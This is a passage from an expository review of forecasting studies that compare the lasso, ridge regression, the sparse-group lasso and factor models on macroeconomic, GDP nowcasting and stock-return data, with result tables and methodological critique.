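That makes 64 of 120 series, whereas chance alone would produce about six. Beyhum and Striaukas see this as complementing the Bayesian results, which compared sparse models with dense ones but not with a mixture of the two.

Two features of the design could inflate the count of rejections. In their simulations, the test rejects too often when the researcher uses too few factors, because a missing factor ends up in the idiosyncratic components. The regressions also leave out the target's own past, so another version of the same price index can stand in for last month's value of the target, which an autoregressive benchmark already uses. But the test never rejected for the ten housing series, which also measure closely related things, so overlap alone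 does not guarantee a rejection.

A rejection over 480 months also does not show how much a forecaster would gain. If one idiosyncratic component has a coefficient of 0.2, and both it and the remaining noise have a variance of one, knowing the coefficient would remove about 4 per cent of the variance that the factors leave unexplained. A forecaster with 240 months of data and 120 uncorrelated components would have to find the right component and estimate its coefficient. By the formula for the lasso's error in the earlier worked example, even the best penalty would reduce that variance by only about 1.5 per cent.

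Beyhum and Striaukas report rejection rates for the macroeconomic data, not forecast errors. Penalized regression has a poor record as a replacement for factors. *How is Machine Learning Useful for Macroeconomic Forecasting?* (Goulet Coulombe, Leroux and colleagues, 2019) found that the lasso, ridge regression and the elastic net did not improve on the standard factor model in tests on five US variables over almost 40 years.

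## Forecast comparisons on revised data

Economists have often compared the forecasts of the lasso, ridge regression and factor models on revised data, and no method has been the most accurate in every comparison. Ridge regression has usually beaten the lasso when the predictors carry little information. Factor models have done well for output and employment, while the lasso has had its best results for consumer prices and investment.

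### Ridge regression and the lasso on six datasets

Shen and Xiu took five of the datasets that Giannone and colleagues had used, updated them where they could, and added a larger panel of individual share returns. For share returns and industrial production, they refitted every model once a year on all the data up to that point. For countries, US states and court circuits, they fitted the models on one part of the data and predicted another, using about 100 different splits. The table gives out-of-sample R-squared in per cent:

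| Target | Test | Benchmark | Ridge regression | Lasso |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly return on US shares above the Treasury bill rate | 1965–2021 | Past average | 0.80 | −12.19 |
| Monthly returns on individual US shares | 1987–2021 | Zero | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| Monthly growth of US industrial production | 1975–2019 | Past average | 15.29 | 15.40 |
| Monthly growth of US industrial production | 1975–2019 | Autoregression | 3.49 | 3.69 |
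| Growth of GDP across countries, 1960–1985 | 100 splits | Average of the fitted countries | 6.58 | −14.58 |
| Change in murder rates across US states | 104 splits | The variables always included in the original study | 0.48 | −1.01 |
| US appeals court rulings on takings | 100 splits | Constant | 26.27 | 20.37 |
| US appeals court rulings on takings | 100 splits | Constant and two facts about the circuit's caseload | 1.89 | −3.43 |

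For industrial production, the lasso's mean squared error relative to the autoregression is 0.2 per cent lower than ridge regression's over 540 monthly forecasts. This difference is far too small to base a choice on.

For yearly share returns, the lasso's squared error was 13 per cent higher than that of ridge regression, mostly because the lasso did badly. Ridge regression beat the past average by less than 1 per cent, which could easily have been luck with only 57 forecasts, and it did well mainly by staying close to that average. The first model in this test had 17 yearly observations for 16 predictors, and ordinary least squares had an out-of-sample R-squared of −81 per cent.

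A few very bad splits pull down the lasso's average for growth across countries. Its standard deviation over the 100 splits is 43.74 percentage points, compared with 4.83 for ridge regression. Without the extreme values, the lasso's average rises to −0.56 per cent, and the gap between the methods shrinks from 21 points to about 7. Each model had about 60 predictors but only 45 countries to learn from. In all the methods, the most influential predictor was the black-market premium on foreign currency, a measure of how open a country is to trade. An earlier study using a variant of the lasso had selected it as the only control. The lasso therefore forecast poorly even though it found the most important predictor.

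The lasso predicted murder rates worse than the benchmark did, even though this was the only dataset for which the Bayesian estimates favoured a very small model. Ridge regression did slightly better than the benchmark, but its gain was smaller than the standard deviation of that gain across the splits (0.84), so both methods are close to useless for this target. Shen and Xiu conclude that the individual signals are weak and that the evidence does not settle whether the true model is sparse or dense.

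Low predictability is common in economics. Shen and Xiu collected 8,129 R-squared values from articles that five leading economics journals published in 2022, and a quarter of the values were below 9.7 per cent. In three finance journals, a quarter were below 5.8 per cent. These are in-sample figures from published work, so typical out-of-sample figures are probably lower.

### How the benchmark changes the verdict

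In forecasts of industrial production growth, ridge regression and the lasso both reduce squared error by about 15 per cent relative to a forecast that repeats the past average. The reduction is less than 4 per cent relative to an autoregression, which, unlike the average, uses the correlation in growth from month to month.

A simple formula links the two comparisons. If a method has an out-of-sample R-squared of $R^2_m$ against the past average, and the autoregression has one of $R^2_a$, then the method's R-squared against the autoregression is

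$$1 - \frac{1 - R^2_m}{1 - R^2_a}$$

If the autoregression alone scores 13 per cent, a method that scores 15.3 per cent improves on it by only 2.6 per cent. Most of the method's apparent gain would come from last month's growth, which a forecaster could use without the other 119 series.

Shen and Xiu changed both the benchmark and the training procedure in this comparison. They first fitted an autoregression, as in the two-step procedure from their theory, and then trained every method on its residuals. The lasso and ridge regression therefore did not shrink the coefficients on the lags.

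For the court rulings, the lasso explains 20 per cent of the variance that a constant leaves unexplained. But it forecasts worse than a stronger benchmark, which adds the number of takings decisions in a circuit and year and an indicator for having none, but includes no characteristics of the judges. Ridge regression has a gain of 1.89 per cent over this benchmark, with a standard deviation of 3.09 points across the splits.

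The choice of benchmark can also reverse the ranking of two models. Shen and Xiu trained two neural networks, which fit flexible nonlinear functions of the predictors, one with a ridge penalty and one with a lasso penalty. For industrial production, the lasso network did better than the ridge network when the benchmark was the past average (19.09 versus 16.94 per cent) but worse when it was the autoregression (5.39 versus 7.09 per cent).

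A benchmark based on economic theory isn't always more accurate than a simpler one. Growth theory predicts that poorer countries grow faster, other things being equal, so Shen and Xiu also tried including GDP per head in 1960 in every model of growth across countries. This made the forecasts less accurate than the simple average.

Allowing for nonlinear effects mattered more for forecasting industrial production than choosing between ridge regression and the lasso. Random forests had an out-of-sample R-squared of 9.08 per cent relative to the autoregression, more than twice that of either linear method.

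### Penalties against factor models

A factor model is harder to beat than an autoregression because it already uses the whole panel. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues found that penalized regressions did not improve on the factor model. They designed their comparison to separate the effect of the penalty from the other differences between forecasting methods.

They used FRED-MD to forecast five US variables: industrial production, the unemployment rate, consumer prices, housing starts, and the gap between the ten-year Treasury rate and the Federal Reserve's policy rate. The horizons were 1, 3, 9, 12 and 24 months, and the test ran from January 1980 to December 2017 with an expanding window. Their factor model also used the target's own lags.

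They applied three penalties (lasso, ridge regression and elastic net) to three versions of the predictors:

- The original series and their lags.
- All the principal components of the series, without discarding the minor ones.
- All the principal components of the series and their lags taken together.

The versions with components can be dense in the series but sparse in the components. Unlike a factor model, a lasso on the components can include the fifteenth and omit the second if that forecasts better. (Another option is to give the regression both the series and their components, as *Who Saw It Coming?* (2026) does in a test on US inflation with data vintages.) With two kinds of cross-validation for each combination, there were 18 penalized models.

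To measure the effect of the penalty, Goulet Coulombe and colleagues convert every squared error into a contribution to out-of-sample R-squared:

$$R^2_{t,h,v,m} = 1 - \frac{e^2_{t,h,v,m}}{\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t}(y_{v,t+h}-\bar y_{v,h})^2}$$

where $e$ is the error of model $m$ for variable $v$ at month $t$ and horizon $h$. They then regress these numbers on an indicator for the feature under study and on a separate constant for each combination of month, variable and horizon. The coefficient on the indicator is the average gain from that feature. Because of the constants, the regression compares models only on the same target in the same month, so one very bad month doesn't count against whichever model was least lucky in it.

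Goulet Coulombe and colleagues still found that the factor model was the best form of shrinkage when they used absolute instead of squared errors, quarterly targets, or a Canadian panel. Adaptive versions of the penalties, which penalize a predictor less if a preliminary estimate of its coefficient is large, gave similar or worse forecasts. Nonlinear methods brought the largest gains, especially at long horizons and in periods of high economic uncertainty, tight credit or falling house prices. The researchers therefore advise forecasters to extract the factor model's components first and then apply a nonlinear method to them. They also list Marcelo Medeiros and co-authors, who studied US inflation, among the economists who improved their forecasts with random forests and boosting.

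The design may have put the penalized regressions at a disadvantage, because their penalty applies to every predictor, including recent values of the target, while the factor model estimates the coefficients on those values without a penalty. For a persistent series such as the unemployment rate, recent values are the most useful predictors, and shrinking their coefficients could reduce accuracy however well the method handles the other 130 series. Shen and Xiu's two-step procedure avoids this problem, but they don't include a factor model in their comparison, so it remains unclear how much penalizing the recent values matters.

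### Real activity and consumer prices

The ranking also depends on the variable being forecast. *Macroeconomic forecasting using penalized regression methods* (Smeekes and Wijler, 2018) compared penalized regressions and factor models on eight monthly US series. Four measured real activity: real income, industrial production, manufacturing and trade sales, and nonfarm employment. The other four were price indices, one for producer prices of finished goods and three for consumer prices.

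Their data were 133 FRED-MD series from January 1959 to June 2015. They estimated each model on the latest ten years, moved the window forward a month at a time, and forecast 1 and 12 months ahead. The benchmark was an autoregression with up to six lags. The penalized regressions did not penalize the target's own lags.

At the 12-month horizon, most of the factor models had significantly lower squared errors than the autoregression for the real series, according to Diebold-Mariano tests. For the consumer price indices, only methods with a lasso penalty beat the autoregression significantly. Ridge regression, which keeps every predictor, was also tested, so selecting predictors seems to have helped in forecasting consumer prices.

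The lasso methods and the factor models had errors of about the same size for the price series, so the difference between them is smaller than the test results suggest. Smeekes and Wijler explain that the lasso's errors varied less from month to month, and a steadier difference is easier to distinguish from zero. A forecaster might value that steadiness even without a lower average error.

They also computed model confidence sets. This procedure starts with all the methods and removes those that are demonstrably worse until it finds no significant differences among the rest. At a confidence level of 75 per cent, nearly every method survived for nearly every series. The main exception was real income, where the lasso methods dropped out. The pairwise tests do not adjust for the number of methods compared, so they may find some differences by chance. The confidence set procedure does adjust,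 which makes it cautious when there are many methods. Together, the results suggest that factor models tend to lead on real activity, but they do not support a firm ranking.

The lasso's choice of predictors may help explain its success in forecasting prices. For all eight targets, the price series it selected most often was the price index from the Institute for Supply Management's survey of manufacturers. This index comes from a single survey question and moves ahead of official prices, and sparse models are well suited to such a strong, specific signal. FRED-MD no longer includes the institute's series, so the lasso's advantage might be smaller if the comparison were repeated on the current file.

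No predictor appeared in all 515 of the 12-month forecasts. De Mol and colleagues had attributed such instability to overlap between series. If so, similar series should replace each other. Smeekes and Wijler checked this for the five housing series that the lasso selected most often when forecasting industrial production. The two most highly correlated, housing starts and building permits in the Northeast, tended to enter the model together. The survey, employment and consumption series that the lasso selected most often also stayed in the model for long stretches and then left it, which looks more like a change in the economy than random switching. Smeekes and Wijler call this evidence anecdotal because it comes from a handful of series.

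### When the lasso holds up on data with common factors

Smeekes and Wijler also used simulations to find out why the lasso can compete in a setting that should favour factor models. Factor models forecast slightly better when a few common factors drove the data and the remaining noise in each series was nearly independent. But when the noise was strongly correlated across series and over time, factor models lost much of their accuracy and the lasso methods did better, even though the data still came from a factor model.

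This is plausible because principal components summarize whatever movement the series share. If groups of series also have noise in common, some components will reflect that noise. In simulations with four factors and strongly correlated noise, most of the standard criteria for choosing the number of factors picked too few, and one group of criteria picked far too many. The lasso doesn't require choosing the number of factors.

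Another set of simulations concerned the transformations that remove trends. Some trending series are cointegrated, which means that they wander individually but keep a stable relationship with each other. Taking month-to-month changes throws that relationship away. Smeekes and Wijler fitted an adaptive lasso with 50 candidate predictors to simulated cointegrated data, both in levels and in changes, using a statistical test to decide which series to difference. The table shows the forecast error relative to least squares on the correct predictors:

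| Speed at which the target returns to the stable relationship | Levels | Changes |
|---|---|---|
| The whole gap each period | 1.13 | 2.14 |
| A tenth of the gap each period | 1.09 | 0.14 |

Differencing nearly doubled the error when the relationship was strong but helped greatly when it was weak. In the weak case, the lasso on differenced data kept hardly any predictors, and its forecasts were close to the average. A forecaster doesn't know which case applies. For the real data, Smeekes and Wijler differenced all the series that needed it, as most researchers do with FRED-MD, so the published comparisons don't show whether the lasso would do better on untransformed data.

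### Forecasting investment through the financial crisis

The strongest results for sparse methods against factor models come from quarterly national accounts. Jokubaitis, Celov and Leipus (2019), in *Sparse structures with LASSO through Principal Components*, forecast investment, private consumption, imports and exports for the United States and four European countries, using up to 2,400 monthly series. Their test covers 2005 to early 2019. They used revised values, but for each forecast date they removed the months that agencies would not yet have published and filled the gaps with simple time-series forecasts, which makes the test more realistic than most tests on revised data.

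They forecast four quarters at each date: the previous one, whose official figure is still unpublished, the current one (a nowcast), and the next two. They also tried a hybrid method. It uses the lasso to choose a set of series, computes the principal components of that set, and runs a second lasso on the components. The table gives root mean squared errors for US investment with an expanding window:

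| Method | Nowcast, 2005–07 | Nowcast, 2008–14 | Nowcast, 2015–19 | Nowcast, whole period | Two quarters ahead, whole period |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time-series model of investment alone | 0.84 | 2.56 | 0.99 | 1.48 | 1.91 |
| Static factor model | 1.45 | 1.96 | 0.90 | 1.30 | 2.13 |
| Dynamic factor model | 1.18 | 1.49 | 1.14 | 1.18 | 1.71 |
| Dynamic factor model on series chosen by the lasso | 0.92 | 1.46 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 1.70 |
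| Lasso | 0.92 | 1.72 | 0.82 | 1.09 | 1.56 |
| Lasso followed by principal components | 0.84 | 1.49 | 0.86 | 1.01 | 1.56 |

The lasso had lower errors than both ordinary factor models over the whole period. Its nowcast error was 27 per cent below that of the time-series model, a statistically significant difference. Two quarters ahead, its error was 18 per cent lower, but the difference was not significant. Using the lasso and a factor model together gave the best nowcasts, and accuracy was almost the same whether the final step was a factor model or a second lasso.

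The crisis years dominate these averages. The time-series model's squared error averaged 6.6 per quarter in the middle period, compared with 0.7 in the calm years before. A method that did somewhat better in 2008 and 2009 could therefore lead the whole table. Before the crisis, the time-series model equalled or beat every method in the table at nowcasting and had the lowest error two quarters ahead.

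Jokubaitis and colleagues attribute the factor models' poor performance mostly to the crisis. Their figures support this for the static model, but not for the dynamic model's nowcasts, which beat the plain lasso's during the crisis, 1.49 to 1.72, and were worse only in the calm years before and after.

The dates of the middle period also look doubtful. If it lasted 28 quarters, the errors in the three periods would imply a nowcast error of about 1.9 for the time-series model over all three periods, not 1.48. A crisis period of about a dozen quarters would fit better, so the split is more reliable for showing which method did well in turbulent times than for identifying the exact years.

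The study compares sparse regression with factor models but not with dense regressions such as ridge. The factor models were also at a disadvantage because the 2,400 series deliberately included some that might be pure noise for the target, such as indicators for foreign economies. Principal components are computed without regard to the target, so irrelevant series can dilute them. Choosing the series first reduced the dynamic factor model's nowcast error by 15 per cent, which suggests that the choice of series was a large part of its problem.

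The hybrid method also forecasts each selected series separately and then combines those forecasts into principal components, instead of forecasting the components directly. This change seems to help. One quarter ahead, a version that did this had an error of 1.36, compared with 1.51 for a version that forecast the components directly. For nowcasts, where some of the monthly data are already available, the difference was only 1.01 against 1.03.

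### Choosing the penalty and the horizon

Most of these contests give the lasso several ways to choose its penalty, and the choice can matter as much as the difference between methods. Jokubaitis and colleagues' results for US investment show that the best number of predictors falls as the horizon gets longer. The variants below differ in how they penalize the coefficients, and so in how many predictors they keep. The errors are again root mean squared errors for the whole test period:

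| Variant | Typical number of predictors kept | Previous quarter | Current quarter | Two quarters ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive lasso | 55 | 0.18 | 1.18 | 1.65 |
| Relaxed lasso (selects, then re-estimates with less shrinkage) | 23–26 | 0.47 | 1.03 | 1.55 |
| Subset selection with a ridge penalty | 2–9 | 0.77 | 1.11 | 1.49 |

The large model is best for the previous quarter, for which almost all the monthly data are available. Some of those monthly series probably measure parts of investment itself, so the task is closer to adding up components than to forecasting. Two quarters ahead, the monthly data are much less informative, and a model with a handful of predictors has the lowest error. Its advantage over the relaxed lasso is modest, about 4 per cent.

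Goulet Coulombe and colleagues found that setting the penalty by K-fold cross-validation or the Bayesian information criterion did better on average than the alternatives, which included choosing the penalty by its forecasts for the end of the estimation sample. Smeekes and Wijler also favored the Bayesian criterion, which was most often the best choice for penalized regressions, followed by validation on the last third of the window. But on the real data, they found that validation at the end of the window did better than K-fold cross-validation, which contradicts Goulet Coulombe and colleagues' result.

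The length of the estimation window doesn't obviously explain the contradiction. Smeekes and Wijler used 120 months and judged each penalty on only 40 of them, which should have made K-fold more attractive. The Bayesian criterion did well in both comparisons and takes little computation, so it is a sensible default for the lasso.

When Jokubaitis and colleagues replaced the expanding window with the latest 13 years, their hybrid method's nowcasts became less accurate in the crisis and more accurate after 2015. A 16-year window improved the nowcasts. The 13-year window contained too little data from turbulent periods, but it let the model drop series that had mattered only in the past.

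### Stock returns

Returns on individual shares are among the hardest economic variables to forecast, but small gains in accuracy can be valuable because an investor can apply them across thousands of shares. In Shen and Xiu's panel of 920 predictors and about 6,200 shares a month, ridge regression explained 0.19 per cent of the variance in returns and the lasso 0.10 per cent. They used the forecasts in a strategy that each month buys the tenth of shares with the highest forecasts and bets against the tenth with the lowest. Over 35 years, the strategy's annual Sharpe ratio (its average return divided by the standard deviation of that return) was 1.64 for ridge regression, 2.13 for a neural network with a ridge penalty, and 1.55 for the network with a lasso penalty. Boosted trees, which also tend to use few predictors, had the lowest ratio, 0.80.

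Much of the recent debate about sparse and dense models in finance is about explaining why some assets earn more than others on average, which is a different task from forecasting. Suppose that small companies' shares return 9 per cent a year on average and large companies' shares 6 per cent. A pricing model can attribute the gap to the risks that investors in small companies bear without helping to predict whether those companies' shares will do well next month.

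The models in this debate build on pricing factors, which are mostly returns on portfolios formed by some characteristic, such as size. (They are not the common components of a factor model, though the two can overlap.) A pricing model combines the factor returns $F$ into a single variable:

$$M_{t+1} = 1 - \lambda'F_{t+1}$$

and chooses the coefficients $\lambda$ so that the average of $M$ times an asset's return, in excess of the safe rate, is zero for each asset. In practice, this amounts to regressing the number one on the factor returns. The target is the same every month, so nothing in the regression is a future value to forecast. The fitted coefficients also give the weights of the portfolio with the highest Sharpe ratio, and researchers test the model by holding that portfolio in later years.

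Dickerson, Julliard and Mueller (2026), in *The Co-Pricing Factor Zoo*, find that dense models are better at explaining the average returns on US shares and corporate bonds together. They considered all 18 quadrillion models that can be formed from 54 factors. Only a handful of factors were likely to belong in the model, among them the slope of the Treasury yield curve and two based on the slow response of prices to company earnings. Yet an average over all the models explained returns better than any small model, including one with just those few factors. The portfolio based on this average had a Sharpe ratio of 1.5 to 1.8 between July 2004 and December 2022.

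The model average still outperformed the small models when Dickerson and colleagues removed the most likely factors from it. They infer that dozens of factors are noisy measures of the same underlying risks, so combining them cancels some of the noise. Weak macroeconomic predictors can be useful together for the same reason. A prior that favoured small models gave worse results than their standard prior, but the average still beat the models from earlier research.

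Their model was also useful for forecasting, although they had not estimated it for that purpose. Its past mean and volatility explained more of the variation in future returns than the usual predictors did. The result connects pricing with forecasting, since the reward for bearing risk can change over time, but it comes from one model and does not show that the best pricing model is generally the best forecasting model.

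Afsharhajari and Li (2026), in *The Virtue of Sparsity in Complexity*, reach the opposite ranking, but only with an extremely large set of candidates. They compare two methods that fit the 180-month estimation window perfectly. Minimum-norm regression, the dense method, minimises the sum of squared coefficients. Basis pursuit, the sparse method, minimises the sum of absolute coefficients and is the limit of the lasso as its penalty falls to zero. It needs at most 180 non-zero coefficients, one for each month, however many candidates there are.

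With fewer candidate factors, the dense portfolio had the higher Sharpe ratio. As the number of candidates grew, the dense portfolio's performance levelled off while the sparse portfolio's kept improving. At 432 million candidates, the sparse portfolio had a Sharpe ratio of 3.59, against 3.53 for the dense portfolio, and smaller pricing errors. An earlier comparison by other researchers stopped at 1,000 candidates per month of data, or 180,000 for this window, well below the number at which the ranking changed.

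The lead of 0.06 is small. If monthly returns are independent and normally distributed, a Sharpe ratio of 3.5 measured over 30 years has a standard error of about 0.2. The two portfolios use the same data and their returns probably move together, so the difference between their Sharpe ratios is estimated more precisely than that, but Afsharhajari and Li call the advantage modest.

Their test also uses "sparse" in an unusual sense. The candidate factors are sines and cosines of random mixtures of company characteristics, and every mixture contains all the characteristics. A model with 180 of these factors is sparse in the factors but dense in the characteristics, so an investor can't use it to identify the few characteristics that matter. Dickerson and colleagues use published factors that have an economic interpretation, and with those factors the dense model did better.

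## Forecast comparisons on data as first published

A test on revised data gives the forecaster figures that nobody had at the time. In tests that remove part of this advantage, the plain lasso has had mixed results. It nowcast US GDP about as well as ridge regression over 2003 to 2021, but less accurately over 2002 to 2017 with a different set of predictors. Most tests that economists call "real-time" reproduce the delays in publication but still use revised data.

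### What a real-time test adds

According to the survey by Babii and colleagues, a forecaster's data change from month to month because agencies publish new figures and revise old ones. A test can reproduce the new releases without the revisions.

Take US GDP for the fourth quarter of 2020. The Bureau of Economic Analysis publishes three estimates of each quarter's GDP, one near the end of each of the three months that follow it. The first estimate for this quarter therefore came out around the end of January 2021, and the others followed in February and March. Meanwhile, monthly and quarterly series that help to predict GDP arrived on their own schedules. Karagiannakis (2025), in *Real-Time GDP Nowcasting in a Data-Rich Mixed-Frequency Environment*, reconstructed the latest figure available at the end of each month:

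| Series | End of January 2021 | End of February 2021 | End of March 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer sentiment | January | February | March |
| Unemployment rate | December | January | February |
| Manufacturing and trade sales | November | November | December |
| Money stock (MZM) | September | October | November |
| Business output | Third quarter | Fourth quarter | Fourth quarter |
| Real GDP | Third quarter | Third quarter | Fourth quarter |

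Karagiannakis downloaded all the data in April 2021 and hid each figure until its usual release date, so any value that appears in two of the monthly files is identical in both. Real GDP for the fourth quarter of 2020, for example, enters only at the end of March, at $18,794 billion, the figure as it stood in April. The Bureau had published two estimates by then, but the reconstruction contains neither. A test on such files can show how well a method copes with missing months, but not how well it copes with figures that are later revised.

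Revisions also affect the scoring, since even revisions that are pure noise shrink the relative gap between methods. If two methods have mean squared errors of 1.0 and 1.1 against the first estimate, and unrelated revisions add 0.5 to both, the gap falls from 10 per cent to about 7.

### The lasso in six countries

In *GDP Nowcasting Performance of Traditional Econometric Models vs Machine-Learning Algorithms*, an International Monetary Fund study, Akepanidtaworn and Akepanidtaworn (2025) compared seven traditional models, eleven machine-learning methods and four averages of machine-learning forecasts for China, France, India, Mauritius, Türkiye and Vietnam. They tested the models on the quarters from early 2018 to early 2024, re-estimating each one every quarter on all earlier data. They describe the test as "pseudo-real-time", but it is a test on revised data because they ignored GDP revisions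 and assumed that every monthly indicator was complete at the end of the quarter.

The traditional models include bridge equations, which average a few monthly indicators over the quarter and regress GDP growth on them by least squares. Mixed-frequency regressions keep the months separate and give each its own weight. The table shows root mean squared errors in percentage points of growth, rounded to whole points in the study. The benchmark is a time-series model of GDP alone.

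| Country | Indicators | Quarters before the first nowcast | Benchmark | Bridge | Dynamic factor model | Lasso | Elastic net | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 90 | 50 | 6 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| France | 77 | 71 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| India | 15 | 67 | 8 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 7 |
| Mauritius | 13 | 15 | 8 | 6 | 8 | 6 | 6 | 9 |
| Türkiye | 55 | 51 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
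| Vietnam | 26 | 26 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The bridge equation and the dynamic factor model each came first in two countries. Sparse methods came first in Türkiye and Mauritius, according to the study's results section and error table, though its introduction names India instead of Mauritius. The mixed-frequency regressions did worse, with errors of 13 and 23 points in Mauritius, where they had many coefficients and few observations. Among the machine-learning methods, the elastic net and the lasso nearly always beat trees, boosting and neural networks. Akepanidtaworn and Akepanidtaworn attribute this to short GDP series, which make flexible methods overfit.

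Many of the differences are too small to show at this level of rounding, and the win in Türkiye depends on the test period. When the two economists tested 2012 to 2017 instead, the bridge equation came first, followed by the random forest and the factor model.

The traditional models also had an advantage. The economists chose the models' predictors by judgement, starting from the lasso's selection and then adding and dropping variables to find the subset with the lowest error. If that search used the test quarters, the bridge equation's predictors were chosen with hindsight. Either way, the bridge equation is a small model, so its success is not evidence for keeping every predictor. The machine-learning methods had a smaller advantage of the same kind, because the study reports the better of two ways of converting monthly data into quarterly data.

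The separate results for the pandemic raise a more serious doubt. For India, the factor model's error is 2 points over the whole test but 10 points over the twelve quarters from 2020 to 2022. That alone would make the whole-period error about 7 points, even if every other nowcast were perfect. The bridge equation's figures conflict in the same way for India, Mauritius, Türkiye and Vietnam, but the lasso's and the elastic net's figures are compatible in all six countries. Either the traditional models were set up differently in the two calculations or one set of figures contains errors. In the pandemic figures for India, the lasso and the elastic net have errors of 6 points, well below those of the bridge equation and the factor model, which reverses the ranking in the main table.

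The study's simulations suggest that sparse methods need a long sample to forecast best. The simulated GDP depended on a few unobserved monthly variables, which shared common factors with 120 observed indicators. With 40 quarters of data, the best method was the three-pass regression filter, a factor method that weights each series by its relation to GDP. Its error was 0.62 times an autoregression's, compared with 0.76 for the elastic net and 0.81 for the lasso. With 200 quarters, more GDP data than most countries have, the elastic net and the lasso did best, with relative errors of 0.37 and 0.38 against 0.42 for the filter.

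### The sparse-group lasso

The plain lasso is awkward for forecasting quarterly GDP from monthly predictors. With 35 monthly series and four quarters of past values for each, a regression has 420 coefficients, while the United States has fewer than 300 quarters of GDP data since the Second World War. The lasso treats the 420 coefficients as unrelated, so it may keep the March and July values of one series and only the May value of another.

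Babii, Ghysels and Striaukas (2020), in *Machine Learning Time Series Regressions With an Application to Nowcasting*, reduce the problem in two steps. They first assume that the weights on a series' past months follow a smooth curve, which they build from simple polynomials. A cubic curve needs four coefficients where twelve separate months need twelve. They then treat the coefficients of each series as a group $G$ and solve

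$$\min_b\ \frac{1}{T}\sum_t (y_t - x_t'b)^2 + 2\lambda\Big[\alpha\sum_j |b_j| + (1-\alpha)\sum_G \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_{j\in G} b_j^2}\,\Big]$$

The first term in the square brackets is the lasso penalty. The second is the Euclidean length of each group's coefficient vector. Its square root lets it set all of a group's coefficients to zero, which the ridge penalty's plain sum of squares cannot do. An $\alpha$ of one gives the plain lasso, and an $\alpha$ of zero gives the group lasso, which keeps or drops whole series. Values in between can also set single coefficients within a series to zero.

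Suppose that the predictors are uncorrelated with a variance of one, that $\lambda$ is 0.6, and that each of three series has two coefficients:

| Series | Least squares | Lasso | Group lasso | Sparse-group lasso, $\alpha=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8, 0.6 | 0.2, 0 | 0.32, 0.24 | 0.24, 0.15 |
| B | 0.3, 0.4 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| C | 0.7, 0.1 | 0.1, 0 | 0.11, 0.02 | 0.10, 0 |

The sparse-group lasso first subtracts $\alpha\lambda$ from each coefficient, as the lasso does, and then shrinks the remaining coefficients in each group by the same proportion. It keeps both coefficients of series A, because their combined size reduces the shrinkage of each, but only one coefficient of series C. The lasso drops A's second coefficient, although it is larger than any coefficient of series B.

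In theory, the upper bound on the squared forecast error grows in proportion to $(\alpha\sqrt{s}+(1-\alpha)\sqrt{g})^2$, where $s$ is the number of non-zero coefficients and $g$ the number of series that matter. If five series matter and each has four non-zero coefficients, this expression is 20 for the lasso ($\alpha=1$), 5 for the group lasso ($\alpha=0$) and about 11 for an equal mix ($\alpha=0.5$). These are upper bounds with unspecified constants, so the actual gain from grouping may be smaller.

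For the empirical test, Babii and colleagues nowcast US GDP growth from the first quarter of 2002 to the second quarter of 2017, always estimating on the latest 60 quarters. They scored the nowcasts against the first GDP estimate. Their main rival was the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's nowcast, which comes from a dynamic factor model. They ran the sparse-group lasso once on 34 of that model's 36 series, and once on 118 series that also included financial data and the attention that *Wall Street Journal* articles gave to 76 topics. The plain lasso, ridge regression and the elastic net used the larger set. The table gives errors relative to an autoregression with one lag:

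| Time before the quarter ends | New York Fed | Sparse-group lasso, 34 series | Sparse-group lasso, 118 series | Lasso | Ridge regression | Elastic net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two months | 0.946 | 0.739 | 0.779 | 0.996 | 0.918 | 0.907 |
| One month | 0.805 | 0.725 | 0.672 | 1.044 | 0.940 | 0.990 |
| None | 0.708 | 0.701 | 0.696 | 1.014 | 0.939 | 0.947 |

On the same series, the sparse-group lasso was clearly more accurate than the New York Fed's forecasts two months before the end of the quarter, with a Diebold-Mariano statistic of about 2.5. By the end of the quarter the two were equally accurate. The extra series improved accuracy mainly one month before the end of the quarter, and most of that improvement came during the financial crisis. At that horizon the median of a survey of professional forecasters was slightly more accurate still, at 0.639.

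The plain lasso did no better than the autoregression. Its squared error was 17 to 23 per cent higher than ridge regression's at all three horizons. The study does not discuss this result, which favours dense models. But both the lasso and ridge regression gave every past month its own coefficient. If they used the same months as the sparse-group lasso, the macroeconomic and news series alone required 636 coefficients, estimated from 60 quarters of data.

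This also makes it hard to tell how much the group penalty contributed, because the sparse-group lasso differed from the plain lasso in its smooth curves too. In the same paper's simulations, which separate the two effects, the sparse-group lasso forecast best in every design, but a plain lasso with smooth curves also did far better than one without them when there were only 50 observations. Much of the empirical gain may therefore come from the curves.

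Over the full period, including the financial crisis, the Diebold-Mariano statistics for the sparse-group lasso's lead over the plain lasso were 1.3, 2.0 and 1.8 at the three horizons. Without the crisis they were −0.3, 1.5 and 0.5, so none of the differences was significant.

It is also unclear how closely this test matches real-time conditions. The paper describes its macroeconomic data as real-time vintages, but explains this as using each series only after its publication lag, which accounts for late publication but not for revisions. If the predictors did contain later revisions, the comparison with the New York Fed could make the new method look better than it is. The comparison with the lasso and ridge regression would still be fair, because all of them used the same data.

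### Staggered releases and 257 predictors

Karagiannakis tested the sparse-group lasso again, among 85 combinations of methods and data treatments. It did worse than the plain lasso for the current quarter, but better on average over five quarters. The data were 257 monthly and quarterly US predictors, with the release delays described above. The test ran from 2003 to early 2021 and used a rolling window of about 130 quarters. Each method forecast the current quarter and the next four. The table gives errors relative to an autoregression with one lag, for forecasts made at the end of each quarter:

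| Method | Current quarter, root mean squared error | All five quarters, root mean squared error | Current quarter, mean absolute error | All five quarters, mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average past growth | 0.74 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Lasso | 0.67 | 0.95 | 0.76 | 1.17 |
| Ridge regression | 0.66 | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.99 |
| Elastic net | 0.68 | 0.91 | 0.77 | 0.99 |
| Sparse-group lasso | 0.75 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.97 |
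| One-factor model | 0.62 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| Boosted factors | 0.60 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.91 |

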